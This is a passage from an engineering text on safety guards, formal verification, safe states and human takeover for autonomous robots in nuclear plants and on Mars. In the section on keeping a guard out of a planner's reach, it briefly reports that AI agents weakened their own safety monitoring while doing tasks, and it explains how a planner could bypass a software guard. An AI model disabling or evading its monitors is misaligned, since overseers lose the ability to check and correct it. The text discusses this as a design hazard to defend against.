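| Main evidence | Complete testing and known failure rates | Formal verification of the rules, development to a safety standard and failure analysis |
| Readiness in 2023 | Usable | Tools missing |

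The rules are well suited to formal verification, which means proving mathematically, or checking exhaustively by computer, that a program has a stated property. Each rule states when it applies and what the robot should do, so a program called a model checker can examine every situation the rules distinguish. It could confirm, for example, that no combination of inputs makes the robot drive towards an obstacle it has detected. The model checker can't do the same for the image classifier, so Anderson and Dennis make no safety claim for that part.

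The researchers had a method for the rule-based design but lacked suitable tools. MCAPL, the software they had for writing and checking such rules, is an academic product that depends on Java. They would have preferred a programming language and an operating system made for safety-critical work that must meet deadlines. A check that ignores time would also pass a robot that always turns away but sometimes does so a second too late. The researchers knew of no tool that could check the program itself, rather than a simplified model of it, against a time limit.

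The design is also less independent than the whiskers. According to *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1* in the online safety case, the robot has no second means of making decisions, and the rules are part of its overall control system. An error in the rules could therefore affect both the robot's ordinary behaviour and its protection. By Anderson and Dennis's definition, this is a control system with a safety function, not a guard. The argument for its safety depends heavily on whether the formal verification is as good as they hope.

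### One-out-of-two voting

The rule-based controller reacts if either the image classifier or the collision sensor reports an obstacle. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting. It makes missed obstacles less likely but false alarms more likely.

Suppose each of two sensors misses 1 per cent of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of checks, and that their errors are independent. If the robot reacts when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both sensors do, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in a check is 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, or about 4 per cent. If the robot reacted only when both sensors agreed, it would have almost no false alarms but would miss more obstacles than with one sensor.

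| Arrangement | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both sensors must agree | 1.99% | 0.04% |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends entirely on independence. In a pond, the same film of dirt might cover both sensors, or a thin hanging cable might be invisible to both. If a share *β* of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects the other too, the chance that both miss an obstacle is roughly

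*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

where *p* is the chance that one sensor misses it. With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925, which is eleven times worse than before. Making each sensor ten times better at avoiding its own separate misses would improve this only to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared causes would remain. If all the causes were shared, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the second sensor would add nothing.

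This is why ONR's guidance for its inspectors covers diversity and segregation as well as duplicate equipment. Duplicates help least with learned software, because two copies of one image classifier learned from the same pictures and will tend to miss the same objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lists such correlated faults as a weakness of ordinary redundancy and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

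Anderson and Dennis avoid relying on the classifier's accuracy. The vote lets the classifier add a warning but never cancel one. If the classifier missed every obstacle, the robot would still react to everything the collision sensor detected, so the chance of a miss would be that sensor's 1 per cent. An unreliable classifier could still cause harm by raising false alarms, because a robot that swerves round an imaginary obstacle may end up closer to a real one.

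### The Safe-ROS inspection robot

By November 2025, researchers at the University of Manchester had a working robot guarded by formally verified rules. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used a Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled commercial robot made by AgileX, to rehearse routine inspections at a British nuclear site. The robot scans its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels. Standard ROS programs use the scans to estimate the robot's position on a stored map and plan a path. These programs work with probabilities and can occasionally cause an unsafe movement, and the researchers didn't try to verify them.

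The guard has one rule: if the robot detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it must stop immediately. It works in three steps:

1. A Java program reads each lidar scan and finds the shortest distance. If this is less than 5 centimetres, it passes "too close" to the guard's decision program.
2. The decision program has a single instruction for this case. It requests a stop and records that the robot has stopped.
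3. A third program, the interceptor, sits between the planner and the wheels. It normally passes on the planner's speed commands, but after a stop request it replaces them with zero.

#### What the researchers proved

The researchers first wrote the rule in a restricted form of English, which a NASA tool called FRET translated into logic:

G(too_close → F stopped)

G means "at all times" and F means "at some time from then on". The model checker AJPF explored every possible run of the decision program and confirmed that whenever the program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.

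This formula is much weaker than the original rule. AJPF can't express time limits, so "immediately" has become "eventually", and a stop an hour later would satisfy the formula. The formula also checks only the program's own record of whether the robot has stopped. The program records "stopped" as soon as it has sent the request, so the formula would hold even if the brakes had failed.

The proof may be weaker still. To test the decision program, the researchers replaced the lidar with a simulated environment that supplies beliefs at random. Their published code for this environment supplies only the belief "stopped", never "too close". Unless "too close" comes from somewhere else, the formula is true only because its condition never arises, and it would also be true of a program that did nothing.

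The researchers verified the interceptor separately with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it sends only zero speeds after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The proof applies to a short Dafny model, but the robot runs a Python program they wrote by hand. In the model, a stop request takes effect when the next speed command arrives, and the proof sets no limit on that delay.

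#### Tests in simulation and in the laboratory

In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The guard stopped it so often near walls and other objects that the researchers had to change the planner's settings to keep its paths out of unsafe areas. The guard still intervened several times after that. This shows that the guard was useful, but also that the planner triggered it frequently, which Anderson and Dennis warn against.

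The researchers then repeated the mission in a laboratory with cones and barrels. They moved some from their mapped positions beforehand and others while the robot was driving. In every case, the robot stopped when it detected an obstacle within the limit. Benjumea and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, how fast the robot was going or how far from the obstacles it stopped, so we can't use the result to estimate how often the guard would fail.

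#### Is 5 centimetres enough?

A robot moving at speed *v* needs a distance

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop, where *t* is the delay before it starts to brake and *a* is its deceleration. *Safe-ROS* gives neither, but a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared are plausible for a small robot on a dry floor.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
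|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 1.0 cm | 0.25 cm | 1.25 cm |
| 0.29 m/s | 2.9 cm | 2.1 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 0.50 m/s | 5.0 cm | 6.25 cm | 11.25 cm |
| 1.00 m/s | 10.0 cm | 25.0 cm | 35.0 cm |

On these assumptions, 5 centimetres is enough only below about 0.3 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot would reach the obstacle at full speed just as the brakes came on. The delay could easily be longer, because a lidar that scans ten times a second may take 0.1 seconds to produce the next scan, before any program reads it. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the highest safe speed falls to 0.2 metres per second.

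A lidar measures distance from itself, not from the edge of the robot. The published extract compares the shortest reading directly with 5 centimetres, so unless other code corrects for the robot's size, an obstacle could touch the robot before the guard reacts.

Engineers could fix the speed problem by limiting the robot's speed, as Anderson did in the pond, or by having the guard calculate a stopping distance from the current speed and add a margin. The second option would require a trustworthy measurement of speed. Safe-ROS estimates motion from the same lidar scans it uses to detect obstacles, so a sensor on the wheels would be a more independent source.

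#### What remained unproved

Benjumea and colleagues say they didn't verify the lidar, the translation of its readings into beliefs, the messages between programs, the motors or the operating system. They also didn't prove that the robot as a whole is safe when the guard and the planner interact, or that stopping is always the right response. British operators or regulators would have to accept the verification tools before anyone used the guard on a nuclear site.

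They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything the present guard does. They chose software because they hope to give it harder tasks, such as guiding the robot back to a door. Until the software does such a task, a cut-off made from whiskers and a relay would be easier to trust.

### A deadlock in deep space

Formal verification is most useful for errors that depend on timing and seldom appear in tests. In May 1999, one such error stopped NASA's Remote Agent, an experimental AI system that planned and carried out activities autonomously on the Deep Space 1 probe. Remote Agent took control and completed 70 per cent of its objectives. About 20 hours later, engineers noticed that it hadn't carried out a command. The part of the system that executed plans had frozen, although the rest of the spacecraft was working normally.

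Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault as a deadlock between two tasks running at the same time:

1. One task checked whether any new event had occurred. None had, so it prepared to sleep until the next one.
2. Before it fell asleep, the other task signalled an event.
3. The sleeping task missed the signal and went on waiting for it.
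4. The other task was waiting for a reply that only the sleeping task could send.

The fix is to make the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt. The error is easy to understand, but it never appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's full system. Testers could choose what the software had to do, but not the exact order in which the steps of its tasks ran. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, and each test run covers just one.

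A model checker tries them all. In 1997, two years before the flight, NASA researchers had used one called SPIN on another part of the same software and found five errors, including one with exactly the same pattern. After the failure in 1999, they tried to find the cause without help from the engineers who had already diagnosed it. They received the code on a Friday, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and by Sunday morning had a model in which the checker found the deadlock. It helped that they knew roughly which programs had been communicating and remembered the error from 1997.

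The earlier work couldn't have prevented the failure, because programmers wrote the faulty code after that work had ended. Reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks, though each run of the checker then took at most 20 seconds. The researchers relied on judgement to simplify the code and didn't prove that every error in it would also appear in the model. A clean result for the model would therefore only probably have applied to the spacecraft.

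Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022), in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, consider strong verification essential for a robot's high-level choices but accept that it may be impossible for tasks such as recognising images. Strong verification suits programs like the one that deadlocked in the Remote Agent, where a limited number of tasks exchange definite signals, but a model checker cannot prove in the same way that a camera will recognise a barrel in fog.

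The mission also had protection against undiscovered errors. A single command, from Earth or from the probe's own fault protection, could switch off the Remote Agent completely. A guard that only checks for dangerous commands would not have detected the deadlock, because the frozen software issued none. Detecting a freeze requires a watchdog timer, a device that acts when a program fails to report on time. Anderson and Dennis include one in their rule-based design.

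The engineers ended the experiment and found the fault the same day. That Friday, the Remote Agent met its remaining objectives in a six-hour run with the fault still in its code. The engineers had written a correction, but the mission team decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

### Keeping the guard out of the planner's reach

In Safe-ROS, the guard and the planner use the same lidar and the same computer. If the lidar misses an object, both miss it, and if the computer freezes, so does the guard. The researchers did use different programming languages for the two systems, and they plan to eventually give each its own sensors and processor.

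A guard also fails if the planner can override or bypass it. In the Dafny model of the interceptor, a message of "false" on the stop channel cancels a stop, whichever program sent it. The version of ROS the researchers used normally lets any connected program post to any channel. A faulty planner could therefore cancel the guard's stop request, or send speeds straight to the wheels, bypassing the interceptor. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only what the interceptor does with the messages it receives.

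Even without malice, a planner that searches for ways to finish its task may disable or weaken a guard that gets in the way, if it can reach the guard's settings. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The whiskers are safe from such interference because they have no settings for a program to change. A guard that needs software can be nearly as safe if it runs on its own hardware. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the safety controller and the decision module on a separate chip, so that they keep working even if malicious software takes over the main processor. The design was meant to counter attacks like Stuxnet, which reprogrammed industrial controllers. The guard can still send information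 to the planner, such as a warning that a stop is close. Information sent from the planner to the guard needs more care, because if the planner has the robot's position or speed wrong, a guard that uses those values will have the same errors.

People sometimes need to change a guard. *S3A* assumes that trusted engineers do this only in person, which is possible at a nuclear site but not on Mars. JPL raised AutoNav's tilt limit by radio, and a guard hard-wired at the old limit would have permanently kept the rover off steeper slopes. A guard on Mars that people can adjust must accept commands through the rover's own radio and computers, which the planner may also be able to use. One solution is for the guard to accept only changes digitally signed with a key that never leaves Earth.

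## Safe states and the return of control to people

A guard may stop a robot somewhere it can't stay. Anderson and Dennis designed whiskers that cut the power to their pond robot's propellers, which is enough only if a drifting robot does no harm. Engineers also have to decide where a robot should end up after a failure and how long it can stay there.

A safe state is a condition the robot can reach unaided and hold without causing harm until people have decided what to do. It has to meet four conditions:

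- The robot can reach it from anywhere in its operating envelope, which is the range of tasks, places and conditions for which engineers have shown the robot fit to work.
- The robot can reach it without help, even if the link is down, and without the part that has just failed.
- The robot can hold it for as long as people need.
- The robot can leave it again without causing new harm.

A fallback is a planned change to a simpler controller, a safe state or human control when normal operation fails. The switch in the Simplex architecture is a fallback to another controller, so the machine may still be moving afterwards. A handover is a fallback that puts a person in control. It works only if somebody is there to accept, so a robot that relies on handovers also needs a safe state in case nobody answers. In an override, a person takes control or cancels an action although the machine hasn't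 asked for help.

### Is it enough to stop?

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and often the best. How well it works depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

| Robot | What stopping achieves | What can still go wrong | Better safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a waste store | It stands still on a level floor | It may block a door or an aisle | Parked clear of exits |
| Rover on a sandy slope | Its wheels stop digging | It may be unable to drive out | Stopped early, on firm ground |
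| Helicopter in flight | Nothing, because it falls without lift | It crashes | Landed upright on level ground |
| Arm halfway through a reactor opening | It doesn't hit anything | The valve behind it can't close | Withdrawn into its enclosure |
| Gripper holding radioactive material | The material stops moving | The gripper may drop it, or hold it where nobody can approach | Material in a shielded container, gripper empty |

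The wheeled robot comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It can stand on a floor even when its battery is flat, and people can usually fetch it.

The rover can also hold its position without power, because toothed brakes lock its wheels. Driving away is harder if the wheels have already dug in, since stopping only keeps them from digging deeper, as Spirit's controllers found. Even an ordinary start can wear the brakes. According to Maimone and colleagues, Perseverance's motors can shift slightly between the brake teeth overnight, and the teeth may scrape as they separate the next day. Since September 2025, the rover has begun each day's driving with a short movement that holds the motors still electrically while the brakes release.

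The arm in Unit 2 has a similar weakness. Its brakes hold it in place without power, but if a brake stuck, as one did in July, the joint couldn't move again. While the arm is in the opening, its sealed enclosure has to serve as part of the containment boundary, and its cameras keep absorbing radiation. The arm can acceptably stop there for a while, but not indefinitely.

A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load in a power cut, which may cause an accident. Engineers can use a spring to keep it closed, but someone may then have to approach the load and free the gripper by hand. A small source that gives 1 millisievert an hour at 2 metres gives 16 at half a metre, because the dose rate rises with the inverse square of the distance. It may be safer for the robot to finish lowering the material into its container than to stop halfway, but this fallback depends on working motors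 and a reliable estimate of the gripper's position.

### How long the robot has to wait

The third condition, holding the safe state, needs a number. The holding time is

*t*(hold) = *t*(contact) + *t*(diagnosis) + *t*(decision) + *t*(command)

where *t*(contact) is the time until people receive the robot's data, *t*(diagnosis) is the time they take to find out what happened, *t*(decision) is the time they need to choose and check a response, and *t*(command) is the time until the robot receives it. On Mars the first and last terms include the signal delay.

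Suppose a rover's drive ends early at 2 p.m. local time, and its data reach the engineers through an orbiter at 6 p.m. They take four hours to find the cause and three to prepare new commands, finishing at 1 a.m. Mars time. The next chance to send commands is at 9 a.m., so the rover waits 4 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 19 hours (the figures are invented). If the diagnosis takes 13 hours instead of four, the engineers miss the 9 a.m. chance and the wait grows by a sol, to nearly 44 hours.

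Recovering from a more serious fault takes longer. On a Thursday in November 2013, a software error put the Curiosity rover into safe mode, in which a spacecraft stops most of its activities and waits for instructions. The team reproduced the error on test equipment the next day and sent the recovery commands early on Sunday, according to *Mars Rover Curiosity Recovers from Software Glitch*. JPL's *Curiosity Out of Safe Mode* (2013) confirms that the rover returned to normal that day. The rover waited about three days, and finding the cause took at most a third of that time.

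The longest planned wait for commands comes during solar conjunction, when Mars is behind the Sun. Controllers stop sending commands because hot gas from the Sun can corrupt radio signals, and a garbled command could make a spacecraft behave unexpectedly (JPL, *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*). The most recent conjunction interrupted contact with NASA's Mars fleet from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Scientific American. The Curiosity team planned for a longer break, from 27 December to 20 January.

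If a rover developed a fault on the first day of a 24-day break in commands, and engineers then needed three days to bring it out of its safe state, as they did in 2013, it would have to hold that state for 27 days. Adding the European standard's ten-day margin to the 24-day break would require a rover that can hold its safe state for 34 days.

Controllers know the dates of the communication break at solar conjunction years ahead, so they can put the rover in a suitable place first. Thompson (2025), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*, describes how the engineers drove Curiosity up onto a ridge to park it safely. They had stopped using the instruments on its arm several days before the break, and had sent the plan for the whole period a couple of weeks earlier.

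People can also become unavailable without warning. On 8 January 2025, wildfires near Los Angeles closed JPL to everyone except emergency staff, and Perseverance's operations stopped for 12 days. The stoppage was half as long as Curiosity's conjunction break, but the team did not have weeks beforehand to choose where to park the rover. A holding time based only on the movements of the planets would not account for unplanned interruptions like this.

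### From ending a drive to safe mode

Most faults on a rover don't need a response as drastic as safe mode. In *Coalescing NASA's Views of Fault and Health Management*, Muirhead and Fesq (2012) set out Curiosity's protection in layers, each of which acts when the one below it hasn't solved the problem:

1. A device protects itself, for example when a motor's controller cuts the current.
2. Software responsible for that part of the rover responds, for example by ending a drive.
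3. The software declares a fault in the whole system and makes a larger change, such as switching to a spare power unit.
4. The rover enters safe mode.

The Curiosity rover's software has more than 1,000 monitors to detect problems and 39 ways to respond, according to Benowitz in *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*. Having so few responses makes them easier to test.

In Curiosity's first seven years on Mars, fault protection prevented or cut short 116 of its 738 attempted drives, or 15.7 per cent. In *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, Rankin, Maimone and colleagues attribute 63 of these to faults in driving and 53 to faults elsewhere in the rover. Even so, Curiosity covered 91.7 per cent of the planned distance. On one drive, the right wheels were in sand while the left were on firmer ground. Slip reached 78.3 per cent, and the drive ended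 when the rover swung round past its limit on heading change. Once such a limit has stopped the rover, it doesn't drive again until people intervene.

According to NASA's *Fault Protection*, safe mode must keep the hardware in a safe state, allow the spacecraft to receive commands and, with some exceptions, allow it to send data. To do this, the spacecraft ends its stored program and switches off equipment it doesn't need. *Curiosity rover enters precautionary safe mode* (Webster, 2016) reports that when the rover entered safe mode in July 2016, it stopped nearly everything except maintaining its health and following a set procedure to resume communication.

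Engineers designed Curiosity to stay in this condition for up to two weeks on the way to Mars and indefinitely on the surface, where it can keep warm, powered and in contact after any single fault. They could not provide the same protection during the landing, because a spacecraft falling through the atmosphere can't pause. Muirhead and Fesq, writing four months before the landing, said that phase could not tolerate even one fault, though engineers were working on a backup.

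#### Protections that stop the robot unnecessarily

Each protection can also stop a robot that is in no danger. In December 2021, Perseverance's arm halted while unfolding because a sideways force exceeded its limit by only 1 newton. Engineers found that the force varied with the rover's tilt and temperature. They raised the limit, but similar stops followed in August and October 2024. They then replaced the general limit with one specific to folding and unfolding, which still keeps the arm within the loads its structure can bear.

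Changing one protection can also trigger another. After engineers adjusted settings to keep the wheels from braking too abruptly, the steering motors began to show high currents on easy ground. The new settings had cut short the software's monitoring of the motors' positions, so the engineers had to extend the monitoring to 120 seconds.

#### A safe mode that did not last

Entering safe mode doesn't guarantee that a spacecraft is in a safe state. MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that had studied the Martian atmosphere since 2014, passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025 with all its systems apparently normal. Controllers never regained contact. A fragment of recovered data showed that MAVEN had entered safe mode but was spinning unusually fast. NASA reported in June 2026 that the spin had led to a loss of battery charge, which cut power to the radio. The review board had not yet established the original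 cause.

MAVEN had entered the right mode but could not stay in it. Conjunction then interrupted the search, though its batteries had probably run down long before. The loss also affects the rovers, because MAVEN relayed some of their data. With fewer orbiters, *t*(contact) can increase even for machines that are working properly.

### Lookout Hill

In late 2024, the Perseverance rover was climbing the rim of Jezero Crater towards a high point that the team called Lookout Hill. Slip had already ended drive after drive on a loose slope. It then returned to manageable levels, but the ground became so bland that visual odometry often found too few features to track. This regularly triggered one of the rover's protections, although the rover was in no trouble.

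On 25 November, the first of three drives across this stretch stopped early. The planners were about to leave for Thanksgiving and wanted the rover to cover a little over 600 metres while they were away. The software normally allowed ten failures of visual odometry before ending a drive. Achenbach, who watched the planners' discussion, reports in *Mars rover drivers face a steep and slippery slog* that they considered raising the limit to 20. Evan Graser, a route planner, warned that the rover might reach a steeper slope with more slip, but the group agreed that the risk was reasonable.

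The rover stopped after about 50 metres and waited for its operators to come back. This was almost certainly the 28 November drive, which Maimone and colleagues say ended after 21 failures in 50 metres.

For the next drive, on 3 December, the planners replaced the standard protection against these failures with their own, which required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. Failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible features and visual odometry worked normally again.

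Visual odometry succeeded in 99.83 per cent of attempts over the mission to December 2025. Nearly half the attempts on this 75-metre stretch failed, and these 34 failures made up 42 per cent of the mission's total, which implies about 81 failures in some 48,000 attempts. At the average rate, about one in twelve 50-metre drives would have a failure, assuming one attempt per metre. Because the failures share a cause, a high average success rate is little help in predicting what will happen on a particular patch of ground.

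#### Why the planners judged it safe

Without visual odometry to measure slip, the wheels could dig in while the software recorded steady progress. The planners relied on the rover's mechanical specifications, which state that it can still free itself after its wheels have rolled 20 metres without moving it forward. That is about twelve turns of each wheel, or 13 minutes at the rover's average speed. The ground was also firm, so the wheels were unlikely to sink.

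The new limit suited the danger better than the old one. The old limit counted every failure to measure slip, however many successes came between them. If the rover attempted one measurement per metre on 28 November, about 29 of its 50 attempts had worked when the limit stopped it. Raising the old limit to 20 had only postponed the stop. The new limit was based on the distance since the last successful measurement, which determines how deep the wheels could have dug.

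The change carried another risk. When visual odometry fails, the rover estimates its position from the turning of its wheels, so 10 per cent slip over 20 metres puts the estimate 2 metres out. An error of that size could matter near a keep-out zone. The planners had seen no obvious obstacles ahead, and one driver compared the ground to a parking lot.

At each stop, the rover could stay on firm ground for as long as the planners needed, including over a holiday, so they had time to work out which protection was causing the trouble and replace it for a single drive. The same reasoning would not have justified the change on the loose slope below.

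### Ingenuity's last flight

Ten months earlier, ground with few visible features had ended the mission of Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than 2 kilograms that had travelled to Mars attached to Perseverance. JPL designed it for up to five test flights, and it made 72.

Ingenuity estimated its motion by dead reckoning, which means adding up measured movements from a known starting point. Small errors accumulate, so the helicopter also tracked features on the ground, as the rover does. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how the helicopter used the features in one image as temporary landmarks and compared later images with them. When too few features matched, it took new landmarks from another image, which does not help when the ground is featureless.

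The main fallback for the Mars helicopter Ingenuity was a program called LAND_NOW, which put it on the ground as quickly as possible if any of a few dozen problems arose. On Flight 53, a problem with the navigation camera's images triggered the program, and the helicopter landed safely after 74 seconds in the air, according to NASA.

Ingenuity had survived an earlier navigation fault on Flight 6. Its software recorded the wrong times for its pictures, and the helicopter swung back and forth as it tried to correct errors that didn't exist. NASA credits its safe landing partly to a control system with a large margin for such errors. It also helped that Ingenuity stopped using the camera just before touchdown, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*. JPL had planned this in case dust from the rotors hid the ground.

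By January 2024, Ingenuity had reached a field of steep sand ripples with few visible features. Its navigation system began having trouble on Flight 70. On Flight 71, navigation problems triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second. SpaceNews reported that this was five times the sideways speed engineers had designed it for. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the landing gear had to absorb up to 25 times as much sideways energy as planned. Ingenuity appeared undamaged.

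Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and determine its location. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began descending 19 seconds after take-off. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

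Losing the camera for the last moments of a landing was harmless, but losing it for those 12 seconds, most of the descent, was dangerous. Without the camera, the helicopter has to estimate its speed from measured accelerations, and it can treat part of gravity as sideways motion if its estimate of its own tilt is wrong. Gravity on Mars is 3.7 metres per second squared, so a tilt error of only 1 degree produces a false acceleration of 3.7 × sin 1° = 0.065 metres per second squared. After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is wrong by roughly 0.8 metres per second, which is more than the 0.5 the helicopter could safely have at touchdown.

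The investigators think Ingenuity hit the slope of a ripple at high sideways speed and tipped abruptly, which overloaded the spinning blades. All four blades broke about a third of the way from the tip. The investigators don't have enough data to settle the details. Fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 may have weakened the blades, and they could have broken just before touchdown.

No fallback could have saved the flight once the camera could no longer track the ground. Ingenuity couldn't hover while it waited for people to reply, and without a good speed estimate it would have drifted. Landing was the only safe state, but landing safely also required a good speed estimate. LAND_NOW would have had the same problem, because it could only make the helicopter land sooner.

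Engineers had designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat, pebbly ground, not for sand ripples. Before Flight 72 the helicopter could have stayed on the ground, but it could leave only by flying over the same bland sand. Its resting place therefore met the first three conditions of a safe state but not the fourth. The team had to give up flying or take the risk. The risk was easy to defend, because the helicopter had been built for five flights and had already made 71. Its electronics kept working after the crash, and Perseverance last received a signal from it on 26 November 2024, the day after the first of the Lookout Hill drives.

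The rover and the helicopter failed in much the same way, but the results were very different. The rover could wait several days for people to find a fix, while the helicopter had only seconds to respond.

### Whether a person can take over

Many fallbacks end with a person in control, on the assumption that they will notice the problem, understand it and still know what to do. Experiments with drivers and pilots have tested each part of this assumption.

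Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied how quickly people resume control when there is no emergency. They put 26 drivers in a simulated automated car travelling at about 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over at various points. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds when only watching the road and 6.1 when reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, in which a real car at that speed would travel about 800 metres.

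In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control. If a system gives only ten seconds' warning before it returns control, the person may therefore have their hands on the wheel but not yet be able to steer competently.

People monitor automation least well when it usually works and they have other things to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 24 volunteers in a simulated cockpit tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They also had to catch the engine faults that the system missed. They caught about 33 per cent when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it switched between high and low. People whose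 only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the faults.

This result is directly relevant to having one operator look after several robots, which saves labour by giving the operator other work. Other work made the volunteers miss faults. They weren't professional pilots and had practised for hours, not years, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a reactor crew. The effect will probably be in the same direction, though, since nuclear regulators warn of the same lapse.

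People may also lose the skills they need to take back control. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A person needs these abilities when a robot stops unexpectedly and needs help. The experiment had no measurements from earlier in the pilots' careers, so it can't show how much of their ability they had lost.

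#### What the designer has to provide

The drivers had to take over a moving car because a motorway has few places to stop quickly. A robot moving at 5 centimetres a second travels only 2 metres in the 40 seconds a driver needed to settle, and it can often stop before anyone takes over. Wherever they can, designers should have the robot reach a safe state before it signals for a person, so that the person can decide what to do next without having to handle an emergency. If the robot can't stop, as with a helicopter, designers shouldn't rely on a handover unless tests show that people can complete it in the time available.

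The person taking control also needs to know what happened before the stop. A live camera picture shows where the robot is, but not which limit it reached or what it was trying to do. Ingenuity's investigators had too little data to reconstruct the landing, so they recommended more robust handling of data when something goes wrong. The equivalent for a robot in a reactor would be a record of the last commands, sensor readings and faults, in order, that survives the loss of the link.

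Operators need to practice diagnosing failures as well as steering. The crew of the Unit 2 arm has rehearsed freeing it from particular failures, which is closer to what the pilots found difficult than more time at the controls would be. Operators who mostly supervise could also do some of the routine work by hand, though it would go slightly slower. Engineers also need working test equipment. The Curiosity team reproduced the 2013 fault in a day because it had a copy of the rover's systems on Earth, but Perseverance's full-size test copy could not drive for months.

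Finally, there must be enough experienced people to take control. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the team that operates Perseverance's wheels, arm and drill lost 25 members, or 53.2 per cent of the team, to layoffs, budget cuts and other jobs. JPL replaced only 40 per cent of them because of budget cuts. The rover continued to work well, and Maimone and colleagues call the period very productive. Still, a robot may be able to wait indefinitely for help, but the people who know how to help it may leave before it needs them, so its owners need to train new operators while it is still running normally.

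## Reliability of hardware under radiation and of learned software

A robot waiting for help needs a working computer to receive its instructions, and radiation can break that computer or corrupt its calculations. These failures are random. Engineers can measure how often they happen, but nobody can predict which part will fail or when. A spare computer is a good remedy because it will probably not fail at the same moment. Software fails systematically. If an image classifier misclassifies a certain kind of pipe as a shadow, it will make the same error whenever it gets the same picture, and so will every copy of it, so a spare computer running the same software does not help.

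### Accumulated dose and single-event upsets

Accumulated radiation dose gradually wears out a chip. Gamma rays leave trapped charge in its insulating layers, and as the charge builds up, the transistors start to switch at the wrong voltages until a circuit stops working. A single-event upset happens suddenly, when one fast particle, such as a proton, leaves a dense track of charge through a memory cell and flips its bit. The chip still works, but the stored value is now wrong. A particle can also cause a latch-up, a short circuit that lasts until the power goes off.

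Inside a damaged reactor, the main concern for electronics is the total radiation dose they absorb. A single gamma ray rarely flips a bit, but the debris and contaminated surfaces emit enormous numbers of them. Neutrons from the debris could also flip some bits, but West, Knapp and colleagues consider gamma rays the likely main source of exposure for robots at nuclear sites (*Radiation tolerance of a small COTS single board computer for mobile robots*, 2022).

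Upsets matter most on Mars, where the dose is low but much of it comes from fast particles. West and colleagues tested a robot computer that fails at about 111 Gy, a dose that would take some 1,500 years to build up on the Martian surface. Yet *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Curiosity rover's main computer corrects about one upset every sol.

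### Dose budgets

Engineers estimate how long a part will last in a reactor with a simple division:

working time = dose the part tolerates ÷ dose rate

A camera that tolerates 1,000 Gy should last about 14 hours at 70 Gy per hour, roughly the rate on Unit 2's rail.

In February 2017, a cleaning robot's camera picture darkened after two hours on that rail. The robot was rated to tolerate 1,000 Gy, and TEPCO's first, mistaken dose rates implied that it had absorbed the full amount, so radiation seemed to explain the failure. The corrected rates imply only about 150 Gy. Either the cameras failed at a fraction of their rated dose, the robot passed a much more radioactive spot, or something other than dose darkened the picture.

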